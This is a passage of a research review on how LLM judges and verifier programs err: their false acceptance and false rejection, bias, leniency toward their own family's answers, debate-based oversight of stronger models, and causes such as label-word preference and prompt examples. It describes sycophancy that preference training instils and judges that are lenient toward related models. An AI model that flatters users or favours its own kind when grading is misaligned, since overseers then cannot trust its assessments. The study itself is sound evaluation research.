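| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 69% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.1% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 44% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 97.9% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41% |

This measure depends on the base rate, which the study doesn't report. A neutral judge, with equal rates of false acceptance and false rejection, would score 1 minus the base rate, so the table can't show which judges are neutral. It can still rank them, because they all marked the same answers. As in Sun and colleagues' results, a Gemini Flash model is lenient, Claude Haiku is stricter than Claude Sonnet, and the OpenAI models are spread out.

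Label bias also depended on the prompt. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff replaced a minimal prompt with long, detailed instructions, false acceptances fell from 83% to 29% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors and from 71% to 28% of GPT-5.6 Terra's, but stayed at 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. For most of these models, then, the measured bias reflects both the model and the prompt.

The high accuracies may be too high because most of the official labels came from the judges themselves. The ten models ran in 60 set-ups in total, and when at least 90% of the set-ups agreed on an answer, their verdict became the official label. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. The researchers labelled the other 47 answers by hand, and those 47 produced 79% of the recorded errors.

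Narrower studies mostly suggest that judges are lenient. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts, using detailed scoring criteria instead of yes-or-no verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored the replies 1.1% lower than the experts did, while Grok 4.3 scored them 2.0% higher, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 6.1% and Qwen Plus 6.6%. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that false acceptance accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small open judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Any such share of errors is hard to interpret without the base rate.

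The third study, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), planted faults in records of clinical actions. Within the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, larger models were better at telling faulty records from sound ones, but this result doesn't measure their bias toward one verdict. MedGemma 27B, which has medical training, did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, especially on medication doses.

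The study estimates that 25% of the strongest judge's flags would be correct if 1% of cases were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. Both figures imply that the judge is about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one. Its discrimination score was 0.81. If that score is the difference between the rates at which it flags faulty and sound cases, the judge catches about 84% of the faults and passes about 97% of the sound cases, so even this judge would lean towards accepting.

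### When the model writes a checking program

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias in all 19 models it compared. Each model rejected valid solutions more often than it accepted invalid ones. The models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions (recall) and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones (specificity). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones.

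Each of these models received the instructions for a task and wrote a program to check other agents' solutions, rather than giving verdicts itself. The 222 tasks involved calling software tools, changing records in a simulated bank or shop, or repairing code. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had never seen, 31.4% of which were valid.

A judge that gives verdicts can accept an unusual answer after seeing it, but a program's author has to anticipate every acceptable answer, and one unjustified condition can make the program reject them all. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless query for looking up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the program rejected all nine. In a shopping task, another program identified office items using a keyword list that lacked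 "headphones", and it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

Programs that rejected every solution to their task produced between 88% and 96% of the false rejections in the nine models' records that Yin and colleagues analysed. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of its 222 programs rejected everything. One of these runs had a recall of 64.0% and a specificity of 95.0%. If a third of its programs rejected everything, the rest had a recall of about 96% and a specificity of about 92.5%, so they leaned slightly towards accepting, if at all.

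The agents' tests often missed the problem. Some agents tested their programs only on solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. Others submitted their programs without ever getting them to accept a valid solution.

Several models appear in both kinds of study. In this table, the first three sets of verdicts come from Sun and colleagues, the fourth from Jain and colleagues, and the figures for programs from Yin and colleagues.

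| Model | Task | Date | Base rate | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verdicts on computer use | July 2026 | 43% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| | Checking programs | October 2026 | 31% | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Verdicts on computer use | July 2026 | 43% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| | Checking programs | October 2026 | 31% | 61.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Verdicts on computer use | July 2026 | 43% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
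| | Checking programs | October 2026 | 31% | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verdicts on code feedback | October 2025 | 92.5% | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| | Checking programs | October 2026 | 31% | 31.7% | 82.5% |

For the first three models, specificity is nearly the same for verdicts and programs, but recall is 23 to 43 points lower for programs. The two tasks are too different for the similarity in specificity to mean much. The change in the direction of bias is harder to dismiss, because all four models leaned towards accepting when they gave verdicts and towards rejecting when they wrote programs. However, Claude Opus 4.8's lean in verdicts was within the range of chance.

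Results also varied with the type of task and the surrounding software. Average recall was 79% for tool calls, 40% for code and 28% for simulated environments. When Qwen3.7 Plus ran in OpenAI's Codex instead of the study's standard agent software, its recall fell from 57.6% to 34.0% and its specificity rose from 82.6% to 92.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on both measures when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the standard software.

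### Why pairwise tests cannot answer the question

Norman and colleagues (June 2026) compared families of judges, but their tests can't detect a lean towards "correct" because every test asked the judge to compare two answers. Their 21 judges came from nine providers and included many of the models in the table of computer-use verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers with objectively correct labels, three Claude models had an average kappa of 0.77 and three GPT models averaged 0.47.

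A judge that compares two answers by score chooses the higher-scoring one, so its threshold for calling a single answer correct doesn't affect the choice. If the judge became lenient enough to accept every answer, that leniency would favor neither one, and its choices would stay the same. When each pair has one right answer and one wrong answer, the share of pairs the judge gets right estimates its AUC. That share would be about 89% for the small Qwen model that answered "YES" to every logic question.

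Pairwise tests do reveal position bias, of which the Claude models had little, but that is a separate fault.

The averages are also unreliable for comparing families on discrimination. The three GPT models are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2024 and March 2026, while the three Claude models all date from October 2025 or later. Kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 across the GPT models, so their average partly reflects their age. The Claude average leaves out Sonnet 4, an older model in the same study that scored 0.63. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

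Among the nine models that appear in both this study and the computer-use comparison, pairwise skill was only weakly related to whether a model leaned toward accepting or rejecting too much. The rank correlation between their kappa on JudgeBench and the gap between their recall and specificity was only −0.15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both did better on JudgeBench than GPT-5.4. On the recordings, however, GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly balanced, while Sonnet accepted too many failures and Haiku rejected too many successes.

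## Does it matter who wrote the answer and what the judge is shown?

A judge's recall and specificity change with the model that wrote the answers, and with whether the judge sees the answer alone or also sees an argument for it, an objection to it or the reference answer.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Gupta and Joshi cite the fall in specificity from 0.68 to 0.17 from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Zhou, Xu and colleagues used 15 models as both answering models and judges: GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, 64 times each. Each judge then marked eight answers per problem from every model, half of them correct where possible. The judges had no reference answers and wrote out their reasoning before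 giving a verdict.

When marking mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Harder problems don't explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues compared specificity only on problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once. Recall changed much less, staying above 0.7 for most pairs of judge and answering model and approaching 1 for the strongest answering models.

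Wrong answers from weak models often contain errors that are easy to spot. One problem asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, rejected the answer. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing conclusions. Stronger models' answers had fewer of these flaws.

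The answering model's strength may not account for the whole drop to 17%, because the judge and the stronger answering model are both Qwen models and may make similar mistakes. But specificity fell for nearly every judge and in all three subjects as the answering models got stronger. It also fell for two judges that reason at length and for one with 235 billion parameters.

A drop like this distorts scores in the stronger model's favour. If the judge's recall is 0.95 for both models, and the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 70%, the judge gives them scores of 63.5% and 91.4%, widening the gap from 20 points to 28. If the judge's specificity had stayed at 0.68 for both, the gap would have shrunk to about 13 points. The usual correction for a judge's scores assumes that its specificity is constant.

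Harder problems, by contrast, make judges reject more correct answers. The false rejection rates quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi (49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest) are for GPT-4o, not for the judge whose specificity fell to 0.17. Specificity did not vary consistently with difficulty, except that the two judges that reason at length caught more errors on easier problems.

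Some of these false rejections happen because a judge without a reference answer works out its own and gets it wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and marked the answer wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

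### Judges are lenient towards their own answers and their family's

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied how closely related the judge and the answering model are. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Three were artificial tasks (Sudoku, a logic puzzle called 3SAT and matrix multiplication), two were sets of mathematics problems, and four tested general or specialist knowledge. The judges saw no reference answers and reasoned step by step before replying "correct" or "incorrect".

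For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues used 21 post-trained models, which are models trained further after learning to predict text. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. The families were Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a group of DeepSeek models built from Qwen models. Some judges in the "other families" setting were therefore judging answers from related models.

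Judges were biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family. In both cases, models that were better at solving the problems had higher false acceptance rates. When judging answers from other families, better problem-solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger models made fewer false rejections but often had higher false acceptance rates, for example when DeepSeek models judged others in their family.

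In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, post-training made models accept more of their own wrong answers but made them better at judging answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while solving. If a model misses an error during that check, it may well miss it again when judging. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. This evidence is weak because a keyword search is a crude measure and the four families differ in many other ways.

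Judges also accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions are similar to their own. For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the judge's solutions were to the answering model's. The pattern held both for the 24 pairs of models from the same family and for the 108 pairs from different families.

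This correlation could arise without favouritism. Strong models probably write similar solutions, and their errors are hard for any judge to catch. A second measure of similarity makes that explanation less likely. Lu and colleagues took the average log-probability per token that each judge gave to the answering model's text, then subtracted that model's average across all judges. This mostly leaves differences between judges marking the same model. False acceptance still rose with similarity, and the slope was 0.24 within families and 0.46 across them. If the rates run from 0 to 1, a 0.1 increase in this measure across families goes with about five more false acceptances per 100 wrong answers.

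### Why accuracy rises with size when false acceptance does not fall

Larger judges were consistently more accurate in this study, even where they accepted more wrong answers, because they also accepted a larger share of the correct ones.

When models judge their own answers, the base rate of correct answers also rises with model size, because larger models solve more problems. Suppose a small model gets 40% of its answers right and judges them with a recall and specificity of 0.7. Its accuracy as a judge is 70%. A larger model gets 80% right and has a recall of 0.95 but a specificity of only 0.5. Its accuracy as a judge is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. That is 16 points higher, even though the false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 50%. Lu and colleagues therefore prefer a measure they call verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the answering model's accuracy.

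### Arguments for and against the answer

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, varied what the judge sees besides the answer. In each of five pairs, a stronger model (the proposer) answered a task and a weaker one judged the answer. The judge saw one of the following:

- **No argument:** only the task and the answer.
- **One side:** the proposer's arguments for its answer as well.
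- **Debate:** arguments from the proposer and from a critic, which was the same model as the proposer in a different role.

The critic could agree with the answer, so it never had to attack one that it thought was correct.

Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems, which have hidden tests. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The table combines the reported error rates with the share of correct answers. The four middle columns are percentages of all answers.

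| Proposer and judge | Judge sees | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | No argument | 69.0 | 4.7 | 17.0 | 9.3 | 94% | 35% |
| | One side | 70.2 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.3 | 95% | 39% |
| | Debate | 70.3 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 95% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | No argument | 56.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 84% | 59% |
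| | One side | 61.7 | 0.8 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 99% | 51% |
| | Debate | 62.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 29.2 | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | No argument | 39.5 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 65% | 60% |
| | One side | 58.0 | 2.5 | 27.7 | 11.8 | 96% | 30% |
| | Debate | 59.7 | 0.8 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 99% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | No argument | 64.0 | 3.7 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 95% | 60% |
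| | One side | 63.1 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 93% | 58% |
| | Debate | 64.3 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 95% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | No argument | 51.4 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 23.5 | 79% | 68% |
| | One side | 54.9 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 21.5 | 84% | 62% |
| | Debate | 57.7 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 19.9 | 88% | 57% |

Two rows are harder to compare with the others. The Gemini answers without an argument come from a different run, in which more answers were correct. The one-sided row for Qwen3-4B covers more problems than the rows around it, so its recall and specificity are approximate.

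On the puzzles, showing the judges only the proposer's argument made both more lenient. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 96% of the correct answers instead of 65%, but rejected only 30% of the wrong ones instead of 60%. J barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.26, while d′ rose from 0.64 to 1.20. Whether the argument improved the judge's discrimination therefore depends on the measure used, but the shift towards accepting is clear either way.

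One-sided arguments can mislead people too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. When an AI adviser argued against someone's correct initial verdict, the person kept that verdict in 49.3% of sessions. Overall, people were right 60.0% of the time after one-sided advice and 70.1% after a debate. The advisers argued for a randomly assigned side, whereas the proposers in the model study defended answers they had chosen.

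In three of the five pairs, showing the judge a debate instead of only one side raised its specificity by 23 to 28 points without lowering recall. But the result for Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the baseline. Compared with seeing no argument, seeing a debate slightly lowered its specificity, and the benefit came from accepting far more of the correct answers.

The debate made almost no difference to gpt-oss-20B. Qwen3-4B became more lenient, but its J stayed at 0.46 in all three conditions, so it lost about as much specificity as it gained in recall.

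Elasky and colleagues argue that a debate helps if the critic can assess the answer better than the judge can alone, and if the judge checks what the critic says. The gpt-oss critic caught only 47% of the wrong answers, while the judge alone caught 60%, so the critic could add little. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic caught 73% and the judge alone caught 35%. The Claude critic caught 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 60% for its judge alone, but it accepted 97% of the correct ones.

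Two programming tasks show why checking matters. The first program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, but it wrongly allowed totals that were too small. On its own, Qwen3.5-35B reran the examples in the task and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge devised a new test and rejected the program. In the second task, a critic correctly told gpt-oss-20B that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 separately, and accepted it.

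Claude Opus labelled the transcripts and found that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. No human checked how reliable these labels were.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. In the three pairs that improved, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw the later exchanges.

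Five pairs are too few for a general rule, and the benefit varies with the set-up. In the larger Qwen pair, showing the judge a debate instead of one side raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain was 7.3 points. With the original instructions and Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, it was 3.3 points, because the stronger judge needed less help.

### With and without a reference answer

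A judge given a reference answer can compare two answers instead of solving the problem itself. That should protect it from its own mistakes and from convincing but wrong reasoning. The evidence comes mostly from separate studies, so different tasks may account for part of the contrast between judging with and without a reference.

*AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks, compares a Qwen3-32B judge with human markers on 300 answers from GPT-5.2. The human markers saw the reference answers, and the judge presumably did too. The judge made 7 false acceptances, and its accuracy of 92.67% implies 15 false rejections. Its recall and specificity were therefore both about 93%, even though a strong model had written the answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model that saw the reference answers agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human labels, but that figure doesn't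 show whether its errors were mostly false acceptances or false rejections.

Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't guarantee high specificity. Thakur and colleagues gave all their trivia judges lists of accepted answers, yet the estimates for Llama-2 70B imply a specificity of only 0.66. Gupta and Joshi describe model-based checkers as comparing a response with a reference. They report one that wrongly accepted 33.6% of answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On the same set, a rule-based checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 10.4%.

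In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by rule-based checkers were correct. Most often, the checkers had rejected them because they differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. A language model can recognise more of these variants, but that flexibility also lets it accept answers that differ from the reference in substance.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded mathematical reasoning. A judge that follows a wrong reference will reject correct answers and may accept wrong ones.

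### Can a judge catch an error in a problem it cannot solve?

Checking an answer may be easier than finding it. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. Lu and colleagues found that judging was more useful for Sudoku, 3SAT and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it.

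Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC puzzles itself, but even without being shown an argument, it accepted 84% of the correct answers and rejected 59% of the wrong ones. Each puzzle comes with worked examples, so a judge can test a proposed rule against them even if it could not find that rule itself.

Zhou and colleagues found less encouraging results on harder problems without such a check. For mathematics problems of medium difficulty, a judge's balanced accuracy correlated strongly (above 0.9) with its ability to solve them. For hard problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, even for the best solvers.

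Judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions with few options. Zhou and colleagues explain this by supposing that the judge solves the question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. A judge that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct answer, so its recall is 0. Its specificity depends on the number of options. If the answering model picks each wrong option equally often, a judge with three options accepts one of the two wrong ones, so its specificity is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options, it accepts one of the nine wrong ones, so its specificity is 8/9 and its balanced accuracy is 0.44.

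A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the answering model. That fits the finding that judges are more lenient towards similar models. When such a judge fails to solve a problem, it should mostly reject correct answers. The specificity of 0.17 is hard to explain this way, because mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers. Unless Qwen2.5-72B kept making the same mistakes as Qwen3-32B, it must often have followed the other model's reasoning and accepted the conclusion.

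A model that can solve a problem may still miss errors in answers to it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved close to 100% of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges on those problems differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because some judges notice subtle errors better than others.

In Elasky and colleagues' study, models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks as proposers and correctly judged 76% to 91% of the answers as critics. A critic that accepted every answer would have been right 60% to 74% of the time, so the higher scores for judging don't show that checking was easier than solving. The critics did beat this baseline by 11 to 28 points, which means they caught some of their own model's errors.

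## Why do judges lean towards accepting?

Subtle errors make it hard for a judge to tell wrong answers from right ones, but they alone do not explain why it then outputs "correct" more often than "incorrect". Researchers have proposed four causes: a bias towards certain words, the examples in the prompt, a tendency to accept an answer whenever the judge finds no error, and training that rewards agreeableness. Experiments have isolated the effects of words and examples, though mostly in tasks other than grading. The evidence for the other two causes is indirect.

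### A preference for one word

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model favours "Yes" before it has read the answer, this preference acts like a fixed amount added to the "Yes" logit.

Here is an invented example with four answers and an added amount of 1.5. The gap is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, so the verdict is "Yes" when the gap is positive.

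| Answer | Gap from the content alone | Verdict | Gap with 1.5 added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly correct | +3 | Yes | +4.5 | Yes |
| Correct but oddly worded | +0.5 | Yes | +2 | Yes |
| Subtly wrong | −1 | No | +0.5 | Yes |
| Plainly wrong | −3 | No | −1.5 | No |

The probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−gap), so for the subtly wrong answer it rises from 27% to 62%. The four answers keep the same order, so the added amount changes the judge's threshold but not how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. Adding 4 instead would make the judge accept all four answers.

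Zhao and colleagues described this kind of bias in 2021, in *Calibrate Before Use*. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the paper found that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, favoured whichever label was most common among the examples in its prompt. To measure this preference separately from the content, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to be classified with "N/A". If a model still gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", the difference must come from those two words or the rest of the prompt.

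Bhatt and Ivanova isolated the effect in newer models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, gave the same reply to about 91% of 1,200 reading-comprehension questions, although "Yes" and "No" were each right half the time. Its accuracy was 59%, and subtracting a constant from each word's score raised that to about 88%. The right constant changed with the model, the questions and the prompt format, so a preference measured on one task is weak evidence about the preference under a grading prompt.

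A model can also seem lenient because it prefers a particular label. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked a small Llama 2 model whether film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It recognised all the positive reviews but only 15% of the negative ones, which looks like a bias towards praise. But when they swapped the labels, the model preferred "(B) Negative", and it still preferred B when that option came first. With the labels "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", it recognised 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones.

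### The examples in the prompt

Ahmad and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on a judge, using the small video judge described earlier. The judge compared answers from two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, with references. Its prompt contained four worked examples, and one, two or three of them ended in the verdict "Yes". For 200 answers per dataset, the generated text was identical in every condition, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judge's examples.

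Two people labelled each answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. By these labels, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were acceptable. The last three columns below are calculated from the reported error counts.

| Dataset | "Yes" examples | Acceptance rate | Difference from human labels (points) | Recall | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
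| NExT-QA | 25% | 58.0% | +1.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| | 50% | 55.5% | −1.0 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| | 50% | 55.0% | −1.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| | 75% | 86.0% | +29.5 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| MSVD-QA | 25% | 64.0% | +0.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| | 50% | 61.5% | −2.0 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| | 50% | 66.0% | +2.5 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| | 75% | 83.0% | +19.5 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Only the set of mostly "Yes" examples moved the acceptance rate far from the human rate. Sensitivity (d′) stayed within the range of the other sets, so the examples seem to have changed the judge's threshold for accepting an answer rather than its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

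It is harder to explain why mostly "No" examples did not have the opposite effect. If the logit gaps were roughly normally distributed and mostly "Yes" examples raised acceptance from 55% to 86%, an equal shift towards "No" would lower it to about 20%. With mostly "No" examples, the judge still accepted 58% of the NExT-QA answers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that it already leaned slightly towards accepting, so the "No" examples first had to cancel that lean. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted fewer answers than human labellers did in three of four cases. The researchers did not record the logits, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

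The experiment is also limited because it tested only one judge model, and the accept-skewed results for both datasets come from the same four examples. Those examples included one causal, two temporal and one descriptive question, while the other sets each had two causal, one temporal and one descriptive. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference can't matter much, because judge-scored accuracy varied by only about nine points between question types. But that variation is between the questions being judged, so it is weak evidence about how an example's question type affects the judge.

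The choice of example can greatly affect the acceptance rate. With a single example in the prompt, the rate on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53% to 71% across five examples. "Yes" examples gave higher rates on average than "No" examples, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA, but on NExT-QA one of the two "Yes" examples gave a slightly lower rate than one of the two "No" examples. In the full tests, the examples could also change the generated answers.

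A judge can also be lenient without skewed examples. With no examples, the judge accepted 77.7% of the answers in the full MSVD-QA test, well above the 63.5% that humans accepted in the sample. Balanced or mostly "No" examples lowered the judge's rate to between 66% and 68%.

### Accepting when no error turns up

A judge usually accepts an answer unless it finds something wrong with it, so it accepts wrong answers when it misses their errors. Suppose a judge rejects an answer only when it reports an error, and it reports one in 25% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones. Its recall is 0.96 and its specificity is 0.25, the same as the example judge's, even though it has no bias towards either verdict word.

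This account fits two results described earlier. Zhou and colleagues' judges missed more errors as the errors became subtler, and in Elasky and colleagues' study, a critic could raise a judge's specificity without lowering its recall.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) adds that judges are often biased towards "positive confirmation", and that they identify incorrect answers much better when they know the right answer themselves. But knowing the right answer also helps a judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so this result doesn't isolate a default of accepting. A cleaner test would give the same judge the same answers under three prompts: "accept unless you find an error", "reject unless you can confirm every step", and one with no rule. If the judge accepts by default, its verdicts without a rule should resemble those under the first rule.

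Sometimes people write a prompt that makes accepting the default. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to mark a reply as correct if any part of it matched the correct answer. It could mark a reply as incorrect only if the reply matched a known wrong answer or directly contradicted the right one. Two of the researchers checked 235 replies and agreed with the judge on 90.2% and 86.0% of them. Because they used the same generous rules, their agreement doesn't show how many accepted replies a stricter marker would have rejected.

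### Training to be agreeable

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected replies in two datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preferred replies were more agreeable by 7 to 11 percentage points. The difference was positive for all three language models that graded the replies, although the strictest flagged inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of replies and the most lenient in 30.6%. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 to 3.4 points.

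Training on such data can teach a model sycophancy, or affirming a user's view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often grows during preference training, and proves that it will grow if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those the training rewards most.

A model that flatters users may still judge third parties harshly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gave seven models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the models assessed the posts independently, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the poster at fault in 94% of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 58%. When they replied to users, the models shifted towards agreement or avoided taking a position. A judge's prompt usually doesn't include a user's view to affirm, so judging is more like the independent assessment.

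Training models to be agreeable could plausibly make them lenient judges, but no published study appears to have trained a judge to be more or less agreeable and then measured how many wrong answers it accepts. Lu and colleagues come closest. They found that post-training made Qwen models more lenient towards their own wrong answers but better at judging answers from other model families. Post-training changes much besides agreeableness, and if it had only made the models more agreeable, they would probably have become more lenient towards all answers. Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models leaned less towards "No" than their base versions did, which could reflect either a push towards agreement or better balance.

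### Evidence of a lean towards "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* seems to contradict all of this, because it reports that models favour "no" in English. The study asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts. A neutral wording offered two named options, such as "Definition" or "Other". Other wordings asked whether the text had the property in question, whether the model agreed that it did, or whether it disagreed. Switching from the neutral wording to a plain yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

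However, those increases are relative to the neutral wording, not to the true share of texts with the property, which was 49.5%. A model without label bias would therefore score about 50% in every column of this table, which is calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Chose the first option, neutral wording | Said "yes", plain question | Said "yes", "Do you agree?" | Said "yes", "Do you disagree?" |
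|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

On the plain question, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma still said "yes" too often. The yes-or-no wording had only weakened their even stronger preference for the first option. The other three models said "no" too often, but they said "yes" too often when asked whether they disagreed, so a general preference for the word "no" doesn't explain their answers. Across the "agree" and "disagree" questions together, the four open models said "yes" between 60% and 65% of the time, and GPT-4o said it 49% of the time.

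Results from Llama 3.3 70B show why it helps to ask both ways. The model answered "yes" in 38% of cases when asked whether it agreed, and in 92% when asked whether it disagreed. On average it favoured the word "yes", but it also favoured the judgement that the property was absent.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence of a lean towards the word "no". They asked four models the same questions in a yes-or-no format and as a choice between two statements with the same meanings as "yes" and "no". They also sorted the questions by whether the model knew the answer. When it didn't, the yes-or-no format produced a stronger negative lean in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning step by step usually strengthened the lean, and supplying relevant context weakened it. Labelling the replies "(A) Yes" and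 "(B) No" reduced the lean in most cases for every model except Mistral.

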